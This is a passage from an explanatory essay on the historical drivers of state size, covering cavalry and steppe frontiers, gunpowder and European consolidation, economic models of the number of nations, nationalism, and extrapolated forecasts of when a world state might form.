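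The simulation also has no nomads. Only farming squares contain polities, so no steppe peoples raid, extort tribute or form confederations. The simulation tests whether more destructive warfare could have favoured large states as it spread from the steppe, but not whether nomads and farmers drove each other to grow.

### Cavalry and its rivals

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, a later study by Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), compared war with other possible causes of social complexity. It tested 17 in all, including irrigation, trade, money, writing, class divisions, human sacrifice, moralising gods and farming. The study used Seshat data on 373 societies in 35 regions, so the doubts about Seshat's coding apply here too. For every combination of causes, it checked how well conditions in one century predicted a society's size, hierarchy and specialisation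 of government in the next.

The best predictor of all three outcomes was the combined spread of cavalry and iron. The variety of a society's weapons and armour and the productivity and age of its farming had smaller effects. No other cause had a consistent effect. Models based on farming and public services did worse by 23 to 63 points on a standard score of statistical fit, where a gap of 10 is usually enough to reject a model. Information systems had only weak and statistically insignificant effects on two of the outcomes, which counts against the view that better records drove the growth of states.

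For size, the best model was

next size = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16H

S is a society's current size score, which rises by one when its population, territory and largest city all grow about tenfold. A is its farm yield, and L is the number of years since farming began. H is 0 before cavalry and iron arrive and 2 once both are present. The arrival of both therefore adds 0.32 to the score in the first century, roughly doubling the society's size. The negative S² term slows growth as societies get larger, so they settle around a new level.

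This supports the view that states grew in jumps, with plateaus between them. If that view is right, the arrival of cavalry and iron is no reason to expect states to keep growing today, because their effect ended long ago.

Turchin and colleagues found that in each major region of Eurasia, the first empire of over a million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. The delay after iron varied much more, which suggests that horses mattered more than iron. But it is hard to be sure, because cavalry and iron spread so closely together that the earlier *Rise of the war machines* combined them into one variable.

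Reverse causation is less of a problem for cavalry than for most of the other candidates. Stateless herders north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, so large empires cannot have caused its invention, though they may have been better able to buy and keep horses. A more serious problem is that cavalry spread across much of Eurasia in the same millennium as coins and alphabetic writing, which makes their effects hard to separate. Having data on hundreds of societies does not fully solve this, because most of them experienced the same wave of change.

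The Americas provide a more independent test of Turchin's loop. Spaniards brought horses there in the sixteenth century, and by the eighteenth the Comanche dominated the southern Great Plains and raided deep into Mexico. Horses clearly made a nomadic people more powerful, but the case supports only that half of the loop. Spain's empire was already vast before the Comanche rose, so pressure from them can't explain how it grew so large.

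### Terrain and farmland

China reunited repeatedly, while Europe stayed divided after Rome fell. Turchin attributes this difference to western Europe being largely sheltered from the steppe. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) explains it without nomads or cavalry.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues start from Jared Diamond's argument that mountains, forests and indented coasts kept Europe divided. The historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is much more mountainous. Over 37 percent of modern China counts as mountainous, compared with little more than 10 percent of Europe. They reply that the location of the mountains matters more than their total area. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from France, whereas China's highest ground lies mainly in the south and west, away from the large plain in the north.

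They tested this with a simulation that divides the map into small cells and uses real data on terrain, climate and farmland. The simulated wars start and end partly by chance, so the researchers report how likely each political map is rather than a single history. In the simulation, terrain alone was enough to unite China and divide Europe. The location of productive farmland was also enough, because northern China has one dominant fertile core and Europe has several smaller ones. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the researchers removed both effects. The simulated Europe ended up with medium-sized states rather than many tiny ones.

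In both simulations, states grow through conquest and mountains make conquest harder. Under both accounts, northern China should also unite early, since it has a large fertile plain and lies near the steppe. China's unity alone is therefore not enough to show which account is right.

Eight of the fifteen Chinese unifications began in the northwest, usually in the Wei River valley, and only three began in the north central region around the Yellow River. This fits a frontier theory better than one based on the great plain, although the Wei valley is also fertile and protected by mountains, which could also explain its success. The south did not produce more unifiers after it became richer, which is stronger evidence for the frontier theory.

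Terrain also changes too slowly to explain why the largest states grew so much in the first millennium BCE. But it may explain Europe's division better than the 2013 simulation does. The test used to score that simulation counts only whether a place belonged to a state of more than 100,000 square kilometres, so it treats thirteenth-century France the same as Tang China. A simulation could therefore score well without explaining why Europe never reunited.

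A better test would be a single simulation with both nomads and differences in farmland, judged by the number and size of states in each region. Researchers could then remove the nomads to see whether terrain and farmland alone are enough for China to unite as often.

### Egypt, Rome and the Inca

According to Turchin and Gavrilets, native dynasties from the south united Egypt four times between about 3100 and 1570 BCE. The first three unifications came before horses reached Egypt. Turchin and Gavrilets point out that grassland and herding peoples surrounded southern Egypt at the time, and that no native dynasty united the country after the grassland turned to desert. These cases may support a general theory of frontiers, but not one based on horses. However, Egypt reached one million square kilometres only under the New Kingdom, after it had adopted the chariot.

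Rome is harder to explain. Turchin and Gavrilets attribute its rise to the frontier between Mediterranean city dwellers and the Celts, which they call a metaethnic frontier, one where very different cultures meet and fight. They cite evidence that expansionist states in Europe over the past two thousand years tended to arise on such frontiers, usually after three centuries or more. But they expect the milder European frontiers to produce smaller states than the steppe did, and Rome was larger than many empires of the dry belt. Cheap transport across the Mediterranean is a simpler explanation for its size.

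The Inca built their empire without horses or steppe nomads. Turchin and colleagues suggest that llamas helped because they could carry supplies, whereas Aztec armies depended on human porters. This is plausible, but the Inca did not ride llamas into battle, so if llamas made the difference, the Inca case supports the importance of transport more than that of mounted warfare.

### War without the steppe

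Turchin and Gavrilets write that steppe nomads lost their military advantage in the eighteenth century, as farming societies began to industrialise, and Russia and China eventually took most of their land. No other group today combines the nomads' mobility with their dependence on a rich neighbour. Pressure from mounted nomads therefore gives no reason to expect larger states in future, even if it explains most of the large empires before 1500.

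A broader version of the theory, in which any intense conflict between societies favours larger ones, could still apply. Turchin and Gavrilets cite the historian Victor Lieberman, who argued that European sea powers took over the nomads' role and put pressure on societies across the world. But this version gives little support to predictions of a lasting world state. Turchin and Gavrilets argue that outside threats have always held large societies together, and a world state would have none. They expect it would split up quickly unless people found a new basis for cooperation.

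The 2013 model leads to the same result. Once a single polity held every square, there would be no more wars to spread ultrasocial traits. Communities would gradually lose these traits, and the risk of a break-up would rise. This follows from the model's assumption that such traits decay without war, and the comparison with historical maps did not test that assumption separately.

Turchin and Gavrilets offer the European Union as a modern example, suggesting that fear of the Soviet Union helped keep its members together and that integration stalled once the threat was gone. Yet most of its members adopted a common currency after the Soviet collapse, so losing an outside enemy did not stop them from giving up more of their independence.

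## Gunpowder and the consolidation of early modern states

As the steppe nomads lost their military advantage, European rulers were fighting one another with cannon, muskets and standing armies, which made war far more expensive than it had been in the Middle Ages. According to one influential theory, the expense ruined most of Europe's small states and left a few large ones in control of the continent.

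### The theory of a military revolution

*State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) describes how war became so expensive. Cannon spread after 1400, and fortresses that had withstood year-long sieges could now fall within hours. Italian engineers responded with the trace italienne, a fortress whose brick-covered earthen bulwarks could withstand cannon fire but were very expensive to build. Winning a battle was no longer enough to control a territory, because an army still had to take one fortress after another. Soldiers also needed training to use firearms, so rulers began to keep permanent armies. Governments regularly spent 80 percent or more of their budgets on war.

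The historian Michael Roberts, who in the 1950s proposed the idea of a military revolution, emphasised the infantry tactics of Maurice of Orange and the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus. Geoffrey Parker put more weight on siege guns and the new fortresses. Richard Bean, an economic historian, argued that these guns and fortresses raised the fixed costs of defence. A ruler needs walls and guns however few subjects he has, so a large state can spread the cost over more taxpayers. Small states could not afford to defend themselves, and larger ones absorbed them.

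The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war", and added that rulers did not set out to build modern states. In a working paper, he argued that pursuing war forced them to extract resources from their subjects and to help people who could lend them money grow richer, with larger and more centralised states as a by-product.

Tilly supported the theory with rough counts of European polities. In 1975 he gave 500 independent units for 1500 and twenty-something for four centuries later, according to Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011). His 1990 book gives about 200 for 1500 and 25 for 1918. The figures for 1500 probably differ because many German lordships and Italian towns were only partly independent. By either count, at least seven in eight polities disappeared.

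*Millennium of European State Formation*, a review of Tilly's work, starts earlier, with more than 1,000 polities around 900 to 1000 CE. If that figure is right, Europe had lost at least half of them by 1500, and siege guns can explain little of that loss.

### Money and victory

Gennaioli and Voth tested whether money had come to decide wars by comparing the tax revenues of the two sides in 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger revenue advantage did not improve its chances. After 1650, the richer side won more often than its opponent, and with the largest advantages it was up to three times as likely to win.

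The evidence for a change around 1650 is weaker than this contrast suggests. Only 253 battles had enough data for a full statistical comparison of the two periods, and 38 of them took place before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue on victory was 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. The date also fits the rise of permanent armies and navies better than the spread of cannon, which had begun more than two centuries earlier.

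The combined tax revenue of Europe's major powers grew from 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 to 4,400 tons around 1780. In England, annual taxes per person rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days of an urban worker's wages, but in the Ottoman Empire they fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland raised half as much revenue as England in 1500 and a twentieth as much in 1780. By 1795 its neighbours had divided up all its territory.

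Gennaioli and Voth explain this divergence with a model of two rulers who can pay to centralise their tax systems. When money has little effect on who wins a war, a ruler has little reason to collect more, since a poorer neighbour might take it from him. When money matters a lot, the ruler of a cohesive country invests heavily in centralisation, while the ruler of a divided one doesn't invest because he would probably lose anyway. After 1650, the chance that taxes would fall relative to wages over a fifty-year period was one in three for divided states and one in eight for cohesive ones.

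The new warfare seems to have favoured rich, cohesive states more than big ones. No state with a very large territory collected high taxes per person, and having a larger population than the enemy had no consistent effect on who won battles. Bean expected large states to benefit most, which these results do not show.

Gunpowder was also not necessary for war to produce a centralised state. China's Warring States period ended when Qin, which had a centralised bureaucracy, conquered its rivals. Gennaioli and Voth nevertheless cite early China as a place where frequent war failed to produce a centralised state.

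### Did war make Europe's states larger?

Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, checked whether small states disappeared. He mapped European states from 1100 to 1790, adding many tiny ones that digital atlases leave out. He counted a territory as a state if it was free of foreign occupation and could levy taxes, so the German city of Lübeck counts from 1226, although it belonged to the Holy Roman Empire. He treated territories with the same ruler as one state.

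Abramson found that small states remained common up to the French Revolution. The average size of a state more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, but only because a few states became enormous. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, smaller than Malta. Small states also tended to last longer than large ones, and this did not change during the military revolution.

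Abramson argues that towns kept states small. Before mass conscription, a state could hire its soldiers, and city-states had the money to do so. Venice collected 60 percent more revenue than France in the fifteenth century. To test this, Abramson divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and compared each square's urban population with the number of states in it.

Independence might also help towns grow, so to isolate the effect of towns on states, he used changes in how well the climate suited cereals such as wheat. These changes affected how many townspeople an area could feed but probably had no direct effect on its borders. Doubling a square's urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state.

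Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) used Abramson's own border data in *War Did Make States* and concluded that war did enlarge states. Their measure of territorial concentration is 1 divided by Taagepera's effective number of polities, so it would equal 1 if a single state held all the land.

| Measure | Earlier value | Value in 1790 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 263 in 1490 | 215 |
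| Average size | 33,000 km² in 1400 | 71,000 km² |
| Median size | 15,100 km² in 1100 | 290 km² |
| Territorial concentration | 0.09 in 1490 | 0.23 |
| Effective number of states | 11 in 1490 | 4.3 |

These results are compatible because the median gives a tiny abbey the same weight as Russia, while concentration depends mostly on the largest states. A few great powers took over much of Europe's land, but about two hundred smaller states survived.

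Cederman and colleagues also tested the effect of war directly, which Abramson had not done. They matched 346 interstate wars to border changes from 1490 to 1790, in five-year steps. Larger states gained far more land from smaller ones when they were at war with each other, and states that had already gained land through war tended to gain more. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but large states were more likely to disappear in peacetime, partly because of dynastic unions.

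States also grew without war. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war over the three centuries, and the Habsburgs acquired much of their early empire through marriage. Some of these peaceful gains may have followed threats, which the study does not count as war. Large states also started more wars, so causation ran in both directions. The study supports Tilly's claim about war, but it does not isolate the effect of gunpowder.

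The timing also fits poorly with the military revolution as an explanation. The number of states in Abramson's data fell by only 48 between 1490 and 1790. If Tilly's figure of 25 for 1918 is comparable, about four-fifths of the decline came after 1790, with the Napoleonic wars and the unification of Germany and Italy. By then, mass conscription and nationalism had changed warfare and politics.

War never united Europe under one ruler. Cederman and colleagues point out that weaker states built up their own armies or formed alliances against stronger ones. In a second atlas, used for later dates, concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century and briefly reached about 0.37 during the Second World War. It fell to 0.17, about the level of the early seventeenth century, after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism and norms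 against conquest may explain the decline.

### Hoffman's tournament

European states expanded much further overseas than within Europe. The historian Philip Hoffman said in History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914. The figure probably includes former colonies such as the United States, since European states ruled only 64 percent of dry land in 1925.

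Gunpowder came from China, and armies across Eurasia used it expertly. Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, explains Europe's later lead with a tournament in which rulers fight for a prize and improve their weapons by using them. In its simplest form, two rulers compete for a prize worth P. Each raises military resources z at a cost of c per unit, and his chance of winning is his share of the total resources. Each also pays a fixed cost to go to war at all. If both choose the best response to the other, the total they raise is

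z₁ + z₂ = P / (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and both rulers pay 1 per unit. Together they raise 50 units, and each can expect a net gain of 25 before the fixed cost. If the second ruler pays 3 per unit, the total falls to 25 units and he can expect only 6.25. With a fixed cost of 10, he would not fight, so there would be no war for either side to learn from. Steady innovation therefore requires fairly evenly matched rivals.

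The economist Dietz Vollrath, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, summarises Hoffman's four conditions as frequent war, heavy spending on it, the use of gunpowder, and few barriers to new technology. Europe met all four, partly because nobody had united it, which its terrain may help to explain. China did not meet all four. A review of Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* notes that China collected little tax and concentrated on defence against nomads, against whom gunpowder weapons were much less effective.

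*Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest* (Hoffman 2006) relies mainly on price data from England, France and Germany to argue that the tournament encouraged military innovation. The personal website heltaher, which summarises Hoffman's argument, reports that English pistols were, in relative terms, a sixth as expensive in 1706 as in 1556. By 1800 a musket cost three to nine times as much in China, relative to food, as in England or France. These figures suggest that Europeans became better at making guns, but they are not evidence that guns decided European conquests.

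### Sharman's objection

Hoffman said in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that gunpowder let a small number of people exercise a lot of influence. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes this for the centuries before industrialisation, arguing that Europeans then had no decisive military advantage over the major powers of Asia and Africa.

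The large, drilled armies of the military revolution rarely left Europe. Overseas expeditions were usually small, and chartered companies organised many of them. Europeans held sea routes and ports, which mattered less to the great land empires. They often depended on local allies or the permission of local rulers. In the Americas, epidemics did much of the damage to indigenous societies. Strong Asian opponents could defeat Europeans on land. Zheng Chenggong's Chinese forces took the main Dutch fort on Taiwan in 1662, and the Mughal Empire defeated the English East India Company in the late 1680s.

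Taagepera's area measurements give Sharman some support. Qing China grew from 6.5 Mm² in 1650 to about 15 Mm² in 1800, when it was larger than the Spanish empire. Europeans were therefore not the only successful conquerors of the period.

India is harder to assign to either side. The East India Company took control of Bengal after 1757, before the age of industrial weapons. Its troops used European drill and guns, as Hoffman would expect, but most of them were Indian, and Indian taxes eventually paid for them.

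### Conquest and diffusion

Taagepera attributed the European empires to technology that advanced faster than other peoples could copy it. Neighbours can copy a conqueror's weapons before he reaches them if technology improves slowly. But if it improves quickly, the gap between his weapons and theirs widens as he reaches peoples farther from where it develops. Conquest therefore becomes easier as the empire expands, until the conquered peoples catch up and the empire falls apart.

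The late nineteenth century fits this idea well. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns arrived within a few decades of each other, and European states divided up most of Africa between about 1880 and 1914. Countries that acquired modern weapons in time could resist. Japan built a modern army and avoided colonisation, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with the help of imported rifles and artillery.

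Gunpowder explains the break-up of the empires less well. Britain lost thirteen American colonies by 1783, and Spain lost its mainland American empire by the 1820s. Colonists of European descent led most of these revolts, and they had always had European weapons, so they did not need to catch up militarily.

After 1945, the European empires broke up even though their lead in the most advanced weapons was larger than ever. Britain tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, and most of its African colonies became independent within the next fifteen years. Colonised peoples could end British rule without matching Britain's weapons, by making the burdens of ruling them outweigh the benefits. The spread of rifles, explosives and political organisation helped them do that.

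In 1978 Taagepera named Russia as the exception because it had kept its empire. Russia has since lost the other Soviet republics but not Siberia, where Russian settlers and their descendants far outnumber the indigenous peoples. Settlers also founded Australia and most of the states in the Americas. Where they took power for themselves, the later spread of technology did not reverse the conquest.

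## Costs and benefits of size, and why states multiplied after 1945

A state that lets a restive province go saves the cost of holding it but has fewer taxpayers to share its other expenses. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore based a theory of the number of states on this kind of trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997).

Courts, embassies and armies cost less per person when more people pay for them. Spolaore notes in *The Economics of Political Borders* (2012) that governments of more populous countries spend a smaller share of national output. But everyone in a state has to live under the same laws, foreign policy and official language. As a state takes in more people, more of them are likely to want something different.

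### The best number of states

Alesina and Spolaore imagine the world's people spread evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position represents both where he lives and what he wants from government, so people who live far apart also disagree. Each state is a segment of length s with its government in the middle. Because people are spread evenly, a state's size in this model means its population rather than its land area.

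Running a government costs k whatever the size of the state, so each citizen pays k/s in tax. A citizen also loses g × a for every unit of distance from the government. Here g is the benefit of a government that suits him perfectly, and a is the rate at which the benefit falls with distance. Distances within a state run from 0 to s/2 and average s/4, so the average cost per person is

C = k/s + gas/4

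A larger state lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−k/s² + ga/4 = 0, which gives s = 2√(k/(ga))

Suppose that k is 1 and ga is 100. The best size is then 0.2, or five states.

| Number of states | Tax per person | Average loss from distance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.3 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
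| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

A world state spends the least on government but has by far the highest total cost. It would have a lower total cost than two states only if ga fell from 100 to below 8, or if a government became more than 12.5 times as expensive to run. In this model, a single state is best only when people want nearly the same things or when a second government would be very expensive.

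### Why voters choose too many states

Majority voting produces more states than this optimum, because the result depends on how many people gain and not on how much the others lose. If a single world state with k at 1 and ga at 6 split in two, everyone's tax would rise from 1 to 2. The half of the population farthest from the old capital would each be a quarter of the line closer to a government. That is worth 1.5 to each of them, so they would gain 0.5 after the extra tax. People in the old capital would be on the new border and lose 2.5. About 58 percent of voters would gain, so the split would pass, although the average cost would rise from 2.5 to 2.75.

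In general, voting leads to √(ga/2k) states, while the best number is √(ga/4k). Voters therefore create about 1.4 times the best number of states, or seven instead of five in the earlier example.

People near the capital could pay those in outlying regions to stay. Such payments have been rare, according to Spolaore (2022) in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*. Governments tax people by income, not by how much they dislike the government, and paying the discontented might mean taking money from poor regions to give to rich ones. The outlying regions may also doubt that the payments would continue once they had agreed to stay. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, also let public spending and openness to trade vary, and still tended to find too many states.

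Dictators might prefer larger states. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, model a ruler who keeps whatever tax he doesn't spend and has to satisfy only a fraction of his subjects. If that fraction is below one half, his state is too large, so democracy should lead to secessions. The economist David Friedman objected, in a review published by the Independent Institute, that a dictator may have to keep everyone content enough not to revolt, in which case the model predicts the same small states under dictatorship as under voting. The effect of democracy therefore depends on how safely a dictator can ignore distant provinces, which the model does not specify.

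### Trade and the size of markets

A large state also has a large home market, which matters less when its neighbours' markets are open. Alesina and colleagues add this by letting ω measure openness, from 0 for completely closed borders to 1 for free trade. If Y is the income per person under free trade, the best size becomes

s = √(4k / (ga − 4(1 − ω)Y))

With free trade the last term disappears, leaving the earlier formula. If k is still 1, ga is still 100 and Y is 16, the best number of states is five under free trade and three with closed borders. If Y were 24, a single world state would be best with closed borders. In this model trade barriers favour a world state, contrary to the common expectation that economic integration leads to political union.

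The evidence that small states need open markets is fairly good. Alesina and colleagues compared growth in up to 113 countries between 1960 and 1999. The correlation between openness and growth was 0.51 among countries with fewer than about 6.7 million people, but only 0.10 among larger ones. They estimated that a country as closed as Argentina would have grown 0.78 percentage points a year faster with ten times as many people. The estimated gain was 0.33 points for a country as open as South Korea and zero for the most open countries.

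Small countries also choose to trade more, so the researchers used geographical features, such as being an island, to isolate the effect of openness. The pattern remained, although some of the estimates were no longer statistically significant. These results show that small open countries lose little growth by being small. They cover only growth within existing borders, so they do not show that people redraw borders for this reason.

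### Friedman's theory of the tax base

Friedman (1977), in *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations*, had reached the opposite conclusion about trade by starting from what rulers can tax. In the abstract, quoted on the blog Isegoria, he assumes that territory goes to whichever state can get the most revenue from it. States should then be large if their main revenue comes from trade and small if it comes from rent on land. If it comes from labour, they should have closed borders or a uniform culture, because workers are easier to tax when leaving is hard.

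River tolls illustrate the argument about trade. If traffic is 12 minus the total toll, a single ruler would charge 6 and collect 36. If two rulers each controlled a stretch, each would charge 4, because neither would care how much traffic his toll took from the other. Together they would collect 32, which is 4 less than the single ruler.

The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because Friedman's is about rulers who tax trade and Alesina and Spolaore's is about citizens who benefit from it. Rich countries now get most of their revenue from taxes on incomes, wages and spending rather than tariffs. For these countries, Friedman's theory predicts culturally uniform states, not large ones. He argued that it fits European history since Roman times, but it allows for three possible tax bases, so it can fit many different patterns of borders.

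### Did trade make states smaller?

Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000), in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, found that the number of countries since 1870 was strongly correlated with trade as a share of output, after they removed the long-term trend from both series. Very few new states appeared between the early 1920s and the Second World War, when free trade collapsed. But dictatorship and the threat of war also spread in those years, and either could have kept empires together.

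The nineteenth century fits the theory badly. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, count 125 countries in 1830 and 54 in 1914, although world trade grew enormously over the period. Colonial conquest accounts for many of the losses, but Italy and Germany also united while Europe's trade was growing quickly, quadrupling as a share of output between 1848 and the early 1870s.

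Gancia and colleagues argue that borders become more costly as trade grows. States can avoid this cost by merging, as the German states did after forming a customs union, or by staying separate and removing the barriers between them through international unions, which became much more common after 1945. If they are right, trade favours small states only where such agreements are available and reliable.

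In *The Incredible Shrinking State*, Lake and O'Mahony (2004) found that the average size of states nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876, then shrank over the twentieth century. They tested economies of scale, openness to trade, differences in what citizens want, and type of government as explanations, but none alone explained the whole trend. In a conference version of the paper, Lake and O'Mahony (2002) tentatively attributed the nineteenth-century rise to a growing number of federal democracies, which tend to be large. Federalism lets regions decide some matters for themselves, so people whose preferences differ from the capital's lose less by belonging to a large state.

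Trade is a particularly weak explanation for decolonisation. Many of the new states, including India and Ghana, protected their industries with high tariffs. If access to world markets had made independence worthwhile, they would probably not have closed their own markets so soon.

### Nationalism

Nationalism explains better than trade does why people wanted independence even when it made them poorer. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues argue in *Nationalism and the Puzzle of Reversing State Size* (2025) that ethnic nationalism was the main reason states stopped growing towards the end of the nineteenth century. They compared changes in borders with maps of where ethnic groups lived. They argue that a state with many ethnic groups tends to shrink, while a state whose dominant group also lives across the border tends to expand. Nationalism can therefore explain both the unification of Germany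 and the break-up of multinational empires, which trade alone cannot.

Spolaore reports that measures of how closely Yugoslavia's peoples were related helped to predict when each republic left. In the Soviet Union, the Bolsheviks drew the Central Asian republics largely along ethnic lines in the 1920s. A 2022 study that Spolaore describes found fewer revolts there than in northeast Kazakhstan, where European settlers did not get a republic of their own. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up along the borders of its republics. Giving each nationality its own republic may have kept the peace for decades but also made it easier for the republics to leave later.

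Africa is the most important exception to the explanation from ethnic nationalism, since it supplied so many of the new states. Its borders largely follow lines that European governments drew with little knowledge of the people living there. African governments agreed in 1964 to keep these borders, even though many of the new states contained dozens of peoples. If ethnic nationalism had determined the map, we would expect independence to have changed the borders. Anticolonial movements wanted to remove a foreign ruler, which did not require a shared ethnicity.

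### Security without size

Before 1945, a small state that became independent risked being conquered. In a 2001 article on the "territorial integrity norm", the political scientist Mark Zacher found that about 80 percent of wars over territory before 1945 led to a transfer of land, compared with about 30 percent afterwards. Tanisha Fazal, in her 2007 book *State Death*, found that states very rarely lost their independence by force after 1945. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

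Both credited a norm against conquest that most governments came to accept. The norm better explains why small states survived than why they formed, and it can discourage secession because it protects the borders of the state that separatists want to leave. Conquest may also have become rarer because it was less profitable, as populations became harder to control and more wealth came from skills and trade than from land.

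Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, show how greater safety could still lead to new states. They let p be the chance that a meeting between citizens of different states leads to conflict, and e the resources that each of them has at stake. In the notation used above, voters then choose

N = √((ga − pe) / 2k)

A large state protects its citizens more cheaply, but this advantage is worth less when conflict is rare, so voters choose more states. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, with ga at 100 and k at 1, they choose five states if pe is 50 and about seven if it is zero. Alesina and Spolaore add that the total amount of conflict may not fall much, because a world with more states has more pairs of foreigners who can quarrel. They left out alliances, which let a small state rely on a larger one's army.

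The superpowers also made independence easier. The United States pressed the Netherlands to leave Indonesia in 1949 and Britain and France to leave Suez in 1956, and the Soviet Union armed many anticolonial movements. Each had an interest in weakening the European empires and winning over their former colonies, which helps explain why so many colonies became independent so quickly. But neither supported independence everywhere. The United States paid for much of France's war in Indochina, and the Soviet Union demanded independence for colonies while refusing it to its own republics.

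Nuclear deterrence made war between the great powers much more dangerous, which protected the allies of both sides. It did less for the dozens of new states that belonged to neither alliance, and nuclear weapons did not help Britain or France keep their colonies. Deterrence probably helped preserve the peace in which states multiplied but did not cause the increase.

### Conquest and trade since 2022

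Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and declared four Ukrainian regions annexed that September. The following month, 143 members of the UN General Assembly voted to condemn the annexation, and only five voted against. In February 2025, a resolution backing Ukraine's territorial integrity received 93 votes, and the United States voted against it with Russia. A month earlier, Donald Trump had declined to rule out using force to take Greenland or the Panama Canal. The norm against conquest has lost some of its support among the most powerful states, which matters most because they are best able to enforce or break it.

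The territorial change has been small so far. At the end of 2025, after almost four years of very costly war, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine. That is roughly 0.12 Mm², or less than one percent of Russia's own area.

Trade has weakened less than governments' commitment to keeping it open. In 2025 the United States raised its average tariff to the highest level since the 1930s, but world trade grew that year. As a share of world output, however, trade has barely risen since 2008.

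The theories give different predictions if either trend continues:

| Explanation | If conquest becomes easier | If trade becomes more restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Alesina and Spolaore's model | larger states | larger states |
| Friedman's tax theory | no clear change | larger if tariffs become a major source of revenue, smaller if they shrink the trade that rulers can tax |
| Ethnic nationalism | states expand towards members of their main group abroad, while multiethnic states still tend to split | no clear change |
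| Norm against conquest | larger states | no clear change |
| Superpower policy | larger if great powers stop protecting small states | no clear change |
| Nuclear deterrence | larger only where states lack nuclear protection | no clear change |

The creation of new states had slowed well before 2022. No country has joined the United Nations since South Sudan in 2011, by far the longest gap in the organisation's history. This fits the theory that stagnant trade weakens the case for independence, but a single pause is weak evidence, especially as few colonies remain. Quebec is evidence against the theory. Alesina and colleagues expected North American free trade to make Quebec's independence more likely, but the province has not voted on it again since the separatists narrowly lost in 1995.

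States that feel less safe can also join an alliance instead of merging. After the invasion of Ukraine, Finland and Sweden gave up long traditions of military non-alignment and joined NATO, in 2023 and 2024 respectively. An alliance gives its members some of the security of a larger state while each keeps its own government, so a more dangerous world may produce larger alliances without larger states.

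## Projected dates for a world state

Theories about trade, war and nationalism help explain why states grow or shrink, but they give no date by which one state might cover the world. Most researchers who have proposed a date set these causes aside and extended a curve fitted to past data. Their dates range from about 2200 to after 5000.

Taagepera credits the sociologist Hornell Hart with first suggesting, in 1931 and 1945, that the areas of record-breaking land empires might follow a logistic curve, which rises ever faster and then levels off near a ceiling. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll estimated in 1967 that a world state had an even chance of existing by 2200. In 1973 Louis Marano assumed that the area of the largest empire grows exponentially and calculated when it would cover all the Earth's dry land. In 1978 Carneiro instead projected when the number of independent polities would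 fall to one.

*Cross-Cultural Research* published several more papers on the question in 2004. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) used 289 cases from a catalogue of archaeological traditions. They fitted a quadratic curve, whose slope changes steadily over time, to 12,000 years of rising political integration. They measured integration with a score rather than a count of states, so the projected date also depends on which score one takes to mean a world state.

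In a 2005 interview, Carneiro called the trend towards a world state irresistible but thought unification would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands", a much vaguer forecast than his earlier one.

| Forecast | Data | Method | Date of a world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart, 1931 and 1945 | areas of record-breaking land empires | logistic curve | Taagepera cites none |
| Naroll, 1967 | historical empires | estimate of probability | even odds by 2200 |
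| Marano, 1973 | area of the largest empire | exponential curve | about 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | number of independent polities | projected decline to one | about 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1978 | combined area of the three largest empires | logistic curve | well after 3000 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | effective number of polities by area | exponential curve | about 3800 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | effective number by population | exponential curve | about 4300 |
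| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | political integration in 289 archaeological cases | quadratic curve | by 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | effective number of states | exponential curves | about 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | largest state's share of land and of people | exponential curves | about 4400 by area, 5300 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | all four series | combined estimate | about 4600 |

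The political scientist Alexander Wendt has guessed that a world state will form in one or two centuries, but he based this on a theory of how states interact rather than on a fitted curve.

### Calculating a date

Taagepera's curve for the effective number of polities by area, N = 1300 e^(−0.0019t), is the easiest to check. A world state in the year t would make N equal to 1, so

1 = 1300 e^(−0.0019t)

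t = ln(1300) / 0.0019 = 7.170 / 0.0019 ≈ 3774

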